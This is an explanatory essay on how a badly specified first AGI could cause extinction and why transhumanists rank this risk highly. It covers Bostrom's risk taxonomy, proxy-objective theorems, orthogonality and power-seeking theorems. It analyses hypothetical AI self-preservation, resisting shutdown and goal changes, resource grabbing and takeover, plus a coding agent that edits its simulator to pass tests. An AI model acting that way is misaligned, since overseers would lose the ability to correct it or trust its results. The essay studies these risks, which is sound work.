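# How a badly specified first artificial general intelligence could cause human extinction, and why many transhumanists rank this risk first

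## What do "first AGI", "superintelligence" and "transhumanist" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable human. For several decades, some philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued that the first machine to go well beyond that level could kill everyone if its goals were slightly wrong, even if its builders meant well. Many who developed this argument were transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, yet they also hope that the same kind of machine will end disease and scarcity.

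### AGI and superintelligence

People disagree about what counts as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They propose scoring systems from 0 to 100% using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because human abilities are narrow, so matching them would not make a machine general. It favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

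In September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as marketing. That month Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man named a definition or a test.

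The systems are very capable. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, some of them from a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. Human researchers still decided what to work on, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the results.

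Whether that already counts as AGI is largely a matter of taste. The extinction argument concerns a more powerful machine that could defeat humanity as a whole. In this context, "first AGI" generally means the first such machine, or the system that soon becomes it.

Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *The Transhumanist FAQ* as an intellect that can radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom (2003) distinguished weak superintelligence from strong. Weak superintelligence is a human-level mind running faster. At a thousand times the speed of a human brain, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Strong superintelligence is smarter in kind, as a human is compared with a dog, whose brain would not produce a human intellect however much it was sped up.

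The weak form explains why writers on this subject move so quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Once a machine thinks as well as a capable person, faster chips and more copies could give it the output of a large research institute running day and night, without any new idea about intelligence.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The makers convey a goal through a specification, which may consist of written rules, a numerical score, examples, or feedback from people. A machine is badly specified when its specification fails to capture what they wanted. Misalignment can occur without malice, and it is a separate problem from misuse. Bostrom also worried about a superintelligence that serves one person or company at everyone else's expense, but that is misuse, because the machine does what its makers intended.

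### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

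"Risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not rule it out. The same standard applies to an AGI that nobody has built yet.

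He divided existential disasters into four classes. The definitions of the last three use the word "posthuman", which means a being that descended or was developed from humans and has abilities far beyond those of present humans.

- **Bangs:** intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.
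- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. Civilisation collapses, for instance, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because their ancestors burned the easily reached coal and oil.
- **Shrieks:** some posthuman world comes about, but it realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's example is an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, which enhances itself until it can impose its own preferences on everyone.
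- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have all but disappeared. Evolutionary competition might do this by favouring colonisers who spend everything they have on further colonisation.

Superintelligence with bad goals appears twice in this scheme, as a bang (the fourth on Bostrom's list) and as a shriek, in which it "takes over and implements the faulty goals". A takeover, in which humans permanently lose control of the future to AI systems, is therefore different from extinction, and it would be an existential disaster even if people survived it.

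A superintelligence that killed every human would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the "annihilate" half of the definition, read literally, would not apply. Bostrom classed the case among bangs anyway, and later writers mostly avoid this problem by referring to human extinction and humanity's potential.

### Where transhumanism came from

Transhumanists believe that the present form of the human species is an early phase of its development. They think people can and should use technology to eliminate ageing and greatly expand their intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and that everyone should be free to accept or refuse such changes. As Bostrom (1998) explained in *What Is Transhumanism?*, they reject the assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant and that politics and economics can change it only slightly.

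The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, in a somewhat different sense. The organised movement began in 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine named after their playful opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In 1990, More defined transhumanism as any philosophy of life that seeks to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its current human form through science and technology, "guided by life-promoting principles and values". He was still defending this definition in *Re: Definitions for Transhumanism* (More, 1998).

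The Extropians had a strong libertarian streak at first, which More later toned down. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that their email list may have mattered more than their conferences. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, though he says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly".

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to develop a version of the movement that academics could take seriously. In its founding mission statement, which Bostrom (1998) circulated in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, the association promised to make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved.

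In the same year, 22 people, including More, Pearce and Bostrom, drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Its wording on danger has since become stronger. The version Bostrom reprinted in 2005 weighs two possible tragedies, one in which technophobia blocks the benefits of technology and one in which a disaster or war involving advanced technology ends intelligent life. The current version, which the board of Humanity+ (the association's later name) adopted in March 2009, lists reducing existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding. Neither version singles out AI as a danger, and the 2009 version stresses the misuse of technology over accidents with it. Bostrom was more direct in the FAQ, where he wrote that the AI systems of 2003 threatened nobody's existence, but that an imprudently designed superintelligence, merely indifferent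 to human welfare, could cause our extinction.

Transhumanists have always differed in their priorities. Democratic transhumanists want governments to regulate the new technologies for safety and spread their benefits widely. David Pearce mainly aims to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Singularitarians put creating smarter-than-human intelligence ahead of everything else.

The label "singularitarian" once covered anyone who believed a "singularity" was coming. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to people who consider greater-than-human intelligence desirable and work to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that year, excluded people who wanted a singularity only for themselves. He also conceded that superintelligences might have no particular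 reason to be fond of humans, in which case "we get broken up into spare atoms". A transhumanist interested mainly in gene therapy can regard all this as remote, but singularitarians cannot, because the event they are working towards might kill them.

### What "singularity" means

The singularity is the expected period of drastic change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word this sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after.

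Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, people might link themselves so closely to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected linking people to computers to be much easier than building pure AI, and so far he seems to have been wrong. The route matters because a superhuman mind built up from a human one would at least start with human motives.

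Vinge expected a sudden break because intelligence speeds up the process that produces it. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would outpace us in the same way, and they could work on designing better minds, as the statistician I. J. Good had already observed in the 1960s. Vinge wrote that physical extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended, and VentureBeat judged that the post-human singularity had not yet arrived even after the November proofs.

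By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" so loosely that Yudkowsky set out to separate three ideas: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim" (*Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky 2007).

He associated the accelerating change view with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when AI will arrive.

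Vinge's event horizon is the idea that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything we have known. In the strong version, the future after such minds appear is also absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as they are to know what they would do.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the idea, this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. A small difference in *k* can then determine whether the process dies out or runs away. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, including itself, and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first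 contains about 117 improvements, and the numbers keep growing until they reach physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims tend to conflict, although the core claims support one another. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to the year 2099 is a prediction, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true, and it assumes slower progress than the strong intelligence explosion claim implies.

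The extinction argument is also hard to reconcile with the strong event horizon, since it predicts something about how a superintelligence would behave. Defenders of the argument have to say that some predictions are still possible, just as a weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure who will win.

### The argument in five premises

Stripped down, the case for extinction runs as follows.

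1. Someone will build a machine that far surpasses humans in general ability.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Wrong goals will lead it to seek power, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal.
4. In a conflict with humanity, it could win.
5. Humans would not survive its victory.

Because of the "may" in premise 2 and the "could" in premise 4, the premises support only the claim that such a machine might kill everyone. Some defenders go further and hold that its goals will almost certainly be wrong, which requires much more evidence.

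An intelligence explosion would make premise 4 easier to believe, but the premise doesn't strictly require one, because a large number of slowly improving machines might also become more powerful than humans. Premise 5 distinguishes extinction from takeover. Someone who accepts the other four premises but doubts the fifth still thinks an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense is possible, but one that leaves people alive.

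## How can a goal that sounds harmless be deadly?

In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem obeys by turning the solar system into a calculator. Bostrom attributed the mistake to its makers, who would "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". In other words, they would treat something people want for the sake of something else as if it were wanted for itself. People want a theorem proved because they are curious or because other work depends on it, and those reasons only make sense if there are people around afterwards. If the makers give the machine the proof as a goal in its own right, its goal doesn't include those reasons.

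Yudkowsky had told the same story a year earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), with the Riemann hypothesis as the problem. According to the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky saw two ways it could happen. A machine that aims to help people might not look far enough ahead to notice that converting the solar system would hurt them. He thought this unlikely, because a machine able to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice, and because its makers would first see many harmless blunders of the same kind. Alternatively, the makers could make proving the hypothesis the machine's only goal, which he said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He added that people who worry about controlling AI often propose milder versions of this, because a bare, fixed order looks safer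 to them than a machine that uses judgement.

The error can be small. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) built a model with only three states. With illustrative numbers, the ordinary state gives no points and takes 100 steps on average to leave. It leads to a stepping stone, where the machine loses 1 point per step. From there the machine can move to a prize worth 100 points, after which it returns to the ordinary state. This loop takes 102 steps on average and gains 99 points, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result.

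Now suppose the makers, knowing that the stepping stone leads to the prize, award 5 points for each step spent there. The loop scores 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but standing still on the stepping stone scores 5 per step, so the machine stands there forever. By the makers' real standard it loses a point at every step, and no policy in the model does worse.

An AI can learn such a bonus from people's choices without anyone writing it by hand. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, and her AI assistant concludes that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues proved that a common method of learning goals from people's choices can make this mistake systematically, because it assumes that people don't consider later consequences when they choose.

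### Paperclips, and why the machine would not stop

The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He chose a silly goal to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. A person running a paperclip factory would eventually get bored or feel sorry for the people nearby. In his story, the makers meant well but made a big mistake in designing the superintelligence's goals.

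A reader may wonder why it would bother with the last few percent of the planet. Yudkowsky had dealt with this in 2001. The extra benefit from converting everything may be extremely small, he wrote, but if nothing in the goal gives any weight to the way things are now, then a tiny gain still beats no gain. Humans happen to be made of usable matter and to live on land with other uses. (Why so many different goals would lead a machine to collect resources is a separate step of the argument, and a later section takes it up.)

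In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named three ways a superintelligence could fail disastrously. In "perverse instantiation", it satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers never intended. If told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into grins, and if its makers rule out tampering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. "Infrastructure profusion" is what happens in the calculator and paperclip stories, where the machine builds endlessly to serve a goal that looked modest. In "mind crime", the machine might simulate people in such detail that the simulations are conscious, perhaps to study human psychology, and then mistreat or delete them.

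Mind crime adds little to the case for extinction, since it could happen without harming any human outside the computer. But it should worry transhumanists who hope to live as uploads, because they would be minds running on a computer and could be its victims.

### The good that nobody measured

A simple example shows what most of these stories have in common. Suppose there are ten units of a resource to divide between two goods. The makers can measure the first, *x*, but not the second, *y*. People value both, with diminishing returns, so the true value of a split is √*x* + √*y*. The machine maximises only √*x*, which is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

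| *x* (measured) | *y* (unmeasured) | Proxy √*x* | True value if √*x* + √*y* | True value if ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.16 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

The even split gives the highest true value, 4.47. Maximising the proxy puts all ten units into *x* and gives a true value of 3.16. If the world starts with most of the resource in *y*, as in the top row, the true value rises at first. People watching the machine move from 1 and 9 to 5 and 5 would see the score rise and things really improve, so they would have every reason to let it continue. Past the even split, the score keeps rising while the true value falls.

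The last column uses natural logarithms in place of square roots. The even split is still best, but the possible loss is now unlimited, because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* shrinks towards zero. Some real goods behave more like the square root and others more like the logarithm. People could live in a world without music, though it would be poorer, but they would die without breathable air, so air is more like the logarithm.

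Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, the world has features that people value, more of any feature is better, and physical limits force trade-offs between them. The machine receives a fixed proxy that rises with some of the features and ignores at least one, and it pushes this proxy towards its highest attainable level. If two conditions hold, the machine will eventually reduce the world's true value to people to or below any given level, however low.

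1. For every level of value, the set of states that are both physically possible and at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
2. At least one ignored feature can fall far enough. How far depends on the level you named.

Diminishing returns guarantee condition 1 if the features contribute separately to value and to resource use, and if increasing any feature always takes at least some minimum amount of resources. The last two columns of the table differ in whether they meet condition 2. With square roots, *y* can fall no lower than zero, where it adds nothing to value, but with logarithms its contribution can fall without limit.

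One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and users have limited attention. Whichever two of the four the proxy goal included, users and designers together ended up worse off than at the start.

The theorem covers only a machine that keeps optimizing a goal nobody ever changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two ways to avoid its result. The machine could hold every ignored feature constant, but it is hard to specify that for features people were unable to list. Or people could revise the proxy at short intervals, each time putting in whatever they currently care about most. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and if people keep the power to revise the proxy. It would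 fail if the machine had a reason to resist revision.

### Why better wording doesn't settle it

Even a goal that sounds kinder than making paperclips, such as "make people happy", can go wrong. In Bostrom's 2014 book, the machine carries it out by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. The makers might instead specify average happiness, which the machine can raise by killing the miserable, or total happiness, which it might raise furthest by replacing humans with more numerous, simpler and more contented minds. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom worried more about subtler failures. A superintelligence could create a "false utopia" that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

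If a machine's goal is to obey orders, people still have to specify the orders correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with King Midas because he got exactly what he asked for and starved. If the machine's goal is instead that people's orders should be fulfilled, it also has a reason to influence which orders they give. The surest way to have every order fulfilled is to make people give only easy orders, or to leave them unable to give any.

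Even a bounded goal, such as "make exactly 100 paperclips", may give a machine endless work, because it can't be completely certain of the count. A camera may be faulty, or someone may steal a clip. If the machine is 99.99% sure and another round of checking would make it 99.9999% sure, it meets the goal better by checking again, then by adding better sensors, and then guards. The makers could tell it to stop at 99%, but many plans reach 99%, including some that begin with building an enormous factory, and nothing in the goal makes the machine choose a modest one. They could penalise it for using resources, but then they would need a complete list of resources.

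Bounded goals are still probably safer, because a modest plan will usually be the easiest to find. Yudkowsky also pointed out that once a machine achieves a goal that nothing can ever undo, it has no further reason to keep itself running.

Makers can fix any one of these failures once they have thought of it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to work out how much makers would have to tell the machine to rule out all of them in advance. Their result applies to goals that judge outcomes, such as "cure cancer", and not to goals that judge actions, such as "imitate what this doctor does". They prove that the makers must convey at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what they want. Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. *D* grows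 as safe outcomes become rarer. The bound is divided by *p* because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the machine needs a long list of alternatives.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers used. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, anything averaging below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and a superintelligence pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001. Then *D* = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999), which is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the makers must convey at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for an AI agent that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

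They also assume that outcomes fall into groups whose values are independent, so that learning about one group reveals nothing about the rest. Human preferences are mostly not independent in this way. Someone who learns that people hate being burned can guess that they would also hate being boiled. The assumption makes safe goals look harder to convey than they probably are, though the paper leaves other kinds of generalisation for future work.

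In the same model, the danger comes from combining a crude goal with great competence. An incompetent machine is harmless. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. Marklund and colleagues also proved that a machine with deliberately limited abilities can do better than no machine at all, even if its goal is a poor proxy for the intended one.

### "It would know what we meant"

Many people's first reaction to the paperclip story is that a machine clever enough to dismantle the Earth would not misread the request. This is a good objection to part of the story, because a superintelligence would know that the people who asked for paperclips did not want to die. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom proposed using this knowledge. Instead of writing out a detailed goal, the makers could have the superintelligence work out what they intended, or what they would want after thinking about it for a very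 long time.

That only works if the machine already has the goal of doing what they intended. Understanding a wish is different from sharing it. A competent con man understands his victim's wishes but doesn't share them. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and knowing this doesn't stop them from using contraceptives. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser could accurately describe what its makers intended and still go on making paperclips, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to do what they intended.

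Bostrom later named the general principle the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. The thesis implies that a brilliant machine with a stupid goal is possible. It does not establish how often makers who are trying to avoid building one would build one anyway, though writers on both sides sometimes argue as if it did.

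Moral realists, who believe moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, have a reason to doubt even the modest version. If it is a fact that killing everyone is wrong, a superintelligence should be able to find that out. Bostrom granted something close to this in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence would surpass us in ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. But the objection also requires that anyone who grasps a moral truth will be moved to act on it. Philosophers have long disagreed about that, and some people seem able to tell right from wrong and not care.

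The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show that some goals are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. If Parfit is right, this man is irrational, however good he is at getting what he wants. Bostrom replied that by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be very good at these things and still be irrational in Parfit's sense, and it would be just as dangerous.

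Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the case for a superintelligence that can outdo humans at everything relies on a broad notion of intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis relies on a narrow one. A machine with intelligence in the broad sense could reflect on its goals and ask whether they were worth pursuing. Their complaint that people use the word loosely is fair, but the danger remains. Skill at finding means to an end is enough for weapons, persuasion and engineering, and a machine can reflect on its goals without giving them up. If it judges a proposed change by its current goals, it will usually reject the change. Even a machine guided by the moral truth might not spare us. Some utilitarians would have trouble explaining why it should keep humans alive if it could make happier beings out of the same resources.

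The orthogonality thesis probably still holds as a claim about what is possible, but it is a much weaker guide to what developers will build. The newer evidence on that question comes from language models.

### What language models change

In August 2026, an employee of the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a longstanding result on a related problem. By November it had succeeded, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge. People have therefore given a machine almost exactly the order in Yudkowsky's 2001 story, and it has carried out that order without destroying the solar system.

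Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about what people want and what horrifies them, and only then do companies train them to act as assistants. By that point the model already has some grasp of what the user meant, and its makers can try to train it to act on that. This counts against the version of the story in which a machine takes an order literally because it has no idea what people mean, since early writers tended to picture programmers installing a goal in a machine that did not yet understand it. The makers' task is easier than spelling out human values from nothing, which also weakens any estimate of how many bits of information they would have to supply by hand.

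We learn less from the proof about the rest of the story. The catastrophe requires a machine with a single permanent goal and the power to take the solar system apart, and Claude had neither. A person asked Claude to solve the problem, which is roughly the arrangement Yudkowsky recommended, where proving the theorem is one way of helping whoever asked.

The proof did not reassure Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same process might enrich it further. Yudkowsky expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

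Training a model on whether its code passes tests also creates a proxy problem, because passing tests is a measurable stand-in for being good code. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing its simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent could do this even if it understood perfectly what its employers wanted.

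They add that companies usually fix a model's parameters before release, so the finished model is not explicitly maximising any such score, and that nobody has yet established when such a model would behave as if it were. The original examples now look wrong about the source of the mistake. A badly worded request is a minor danger with a machine that knows what people mean, and the larger worry is what its makers rewarded during training.

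## Why would a machine with the wrong goal seek power?

The third premise of the extinction argument is that a machine would have a reason to stop its makers from retraining it, and to gather money, computers and raw materials, almost regardless of its goal. Without such a reason, a machine with a slightly wrong goal might be only a nuisance. If it cared too much about keeping code short, for example, people would complain and its makers would retrain it.

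Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

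### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) described several of these shared goals. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper at a conference in 2008, he used the example of a robot built to play chess, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made many of the same points but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

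The first reason is self-preservation. If someone unplugs the chess robot, it can't play any more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that if the robot expects an engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently, and a goal about chess includes no objection to murder. The robot only needs a goal that extends into the future and some prospect of serving that goal later. It doesn't have to value its own existence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that adults at some of his lectures stood up and screamed at him, while his nine-year-old nephew understood the argument easily.

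The reasoning fails when the goal would be better achieved without the machine. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the weaker one may destroy itself to leave the stronger one in charge. Software can also copy itself, so it may have little reason to protect any particular copy, but someone trying to switch it off would then have to stop every copy.

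A machine also has a reason to keep its present goals. If engineers changed the chess robot to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, so the change is bad by its current goal. Bostrom considered preserving goals more fundamental than survival for software, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. But a machine facing shutdown might accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones, and a bankrupt one might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A machine might also adopt revenge as a goal, and let others know it, to deter attacks.

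*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. If a machine drops its chess goal at noon, it can ignore chess that afternoon without being irrational, because it no longer has that goal. This is a reasonable point about rationality, but it applies less well to the machine Omohundro had in mind, which compares possible futures before it acts. Just before noon, that machine still judges futures by its chess goal, so it would give a lower rating to a future in which it drops the goal, because that future contains fewer games.

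Better cognition is useful for similar reasons. A faster search algorithm takes the robot some effort once and improves its play from then on. Omohundro also expected machines to remove inconsistencies in their preferences, because someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Bostrom was more cautious, arguing that an agent nobody is trying to exploit loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and that one with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever itself. Cognition can also stop being useful, as when a sea squirt larva finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

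Building a better mind can also be dangerous, and the economist Joshua Gans modelled this danger in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). Under some methods of self-improvement, a paperclip-making AI would face the same problem as its human makers, because the more powerful system it created might take the resources for itself. The AI might therefore avoid creating such a system.

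The last item is resources. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence with no rivals to impress would want more than a modest supply, because a machine that could build self-copying space probes would need to launch only one successful probe to begin colonising much of the observable universe. Even if it cared only about what happened on one planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to build computers for planning and defences for that planet.

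It would have less reason to expand if it lacked such technology, or if other powerful agents already owned everything within reach. Some tasks are also too short for gathering resources to help. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

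### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Because there are so many exceptions, a claim about "most" goals needs a way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) provided one.

In a simple example, a machine can either shut down, which leads to outcome A forever, or stay on and choose whichever of outcomes B, C and D best serves its goal. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of them require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on allowed 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

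Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging, over many possible goals, how well the machine could do from where it is. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*\* is the highest total reward the machine could collect starting from *s*. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the present reward because the machine can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the machine's power after shutdown is 1/2, the average of one draw. While it can still choose among B, C and D, its power is 3/4, the average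 of the highest of three draws.

Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean most of the ways to rearrange a goal, each counted equally, so their theorems don't require anyone to draw goals at random. Suppose a machine values being off (A) at 10, and the three outcomes it can reach by staying on (B, C and D) at 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes. In 6 of them A keeps the 10, and in the other 18 the machine does best by staying on.

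The proof supposes that the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another, with different outcomes in the same pattern. Swapping the matching outcomes then turns any rearrangement that favours the choice with fewer options into one that favours the choice with more. No two rearrangements turn into the same one, so at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour the other. For a machine that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, this means that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, provided shutdown is a dead end and several other lasting outcomes are available. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of scoring the game make it best not to die at once, including ways that have nothing to do with eating dots.

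The theorems assume that the machine follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always does whatever is best for its goal, but real systems rarely do this. The theorems also assume a finite world whose current state the machine can see. They depend on matching patterns that can be hard to find when the world is irregular.

Even in such a world, seeking power isn't always best. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one of two paths gives the machine more power than the other (3/4 versus 2/3), but the path with less power is the better choice for two thirds of randomly drawn goals.

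Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal machines would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They wrote that their results don't prove a superintelligence would seek power, and that they did not yet understand when seeking power would disempower others.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom argues that things like resources would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow objects that although being a billionaire would help him with his goals, he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

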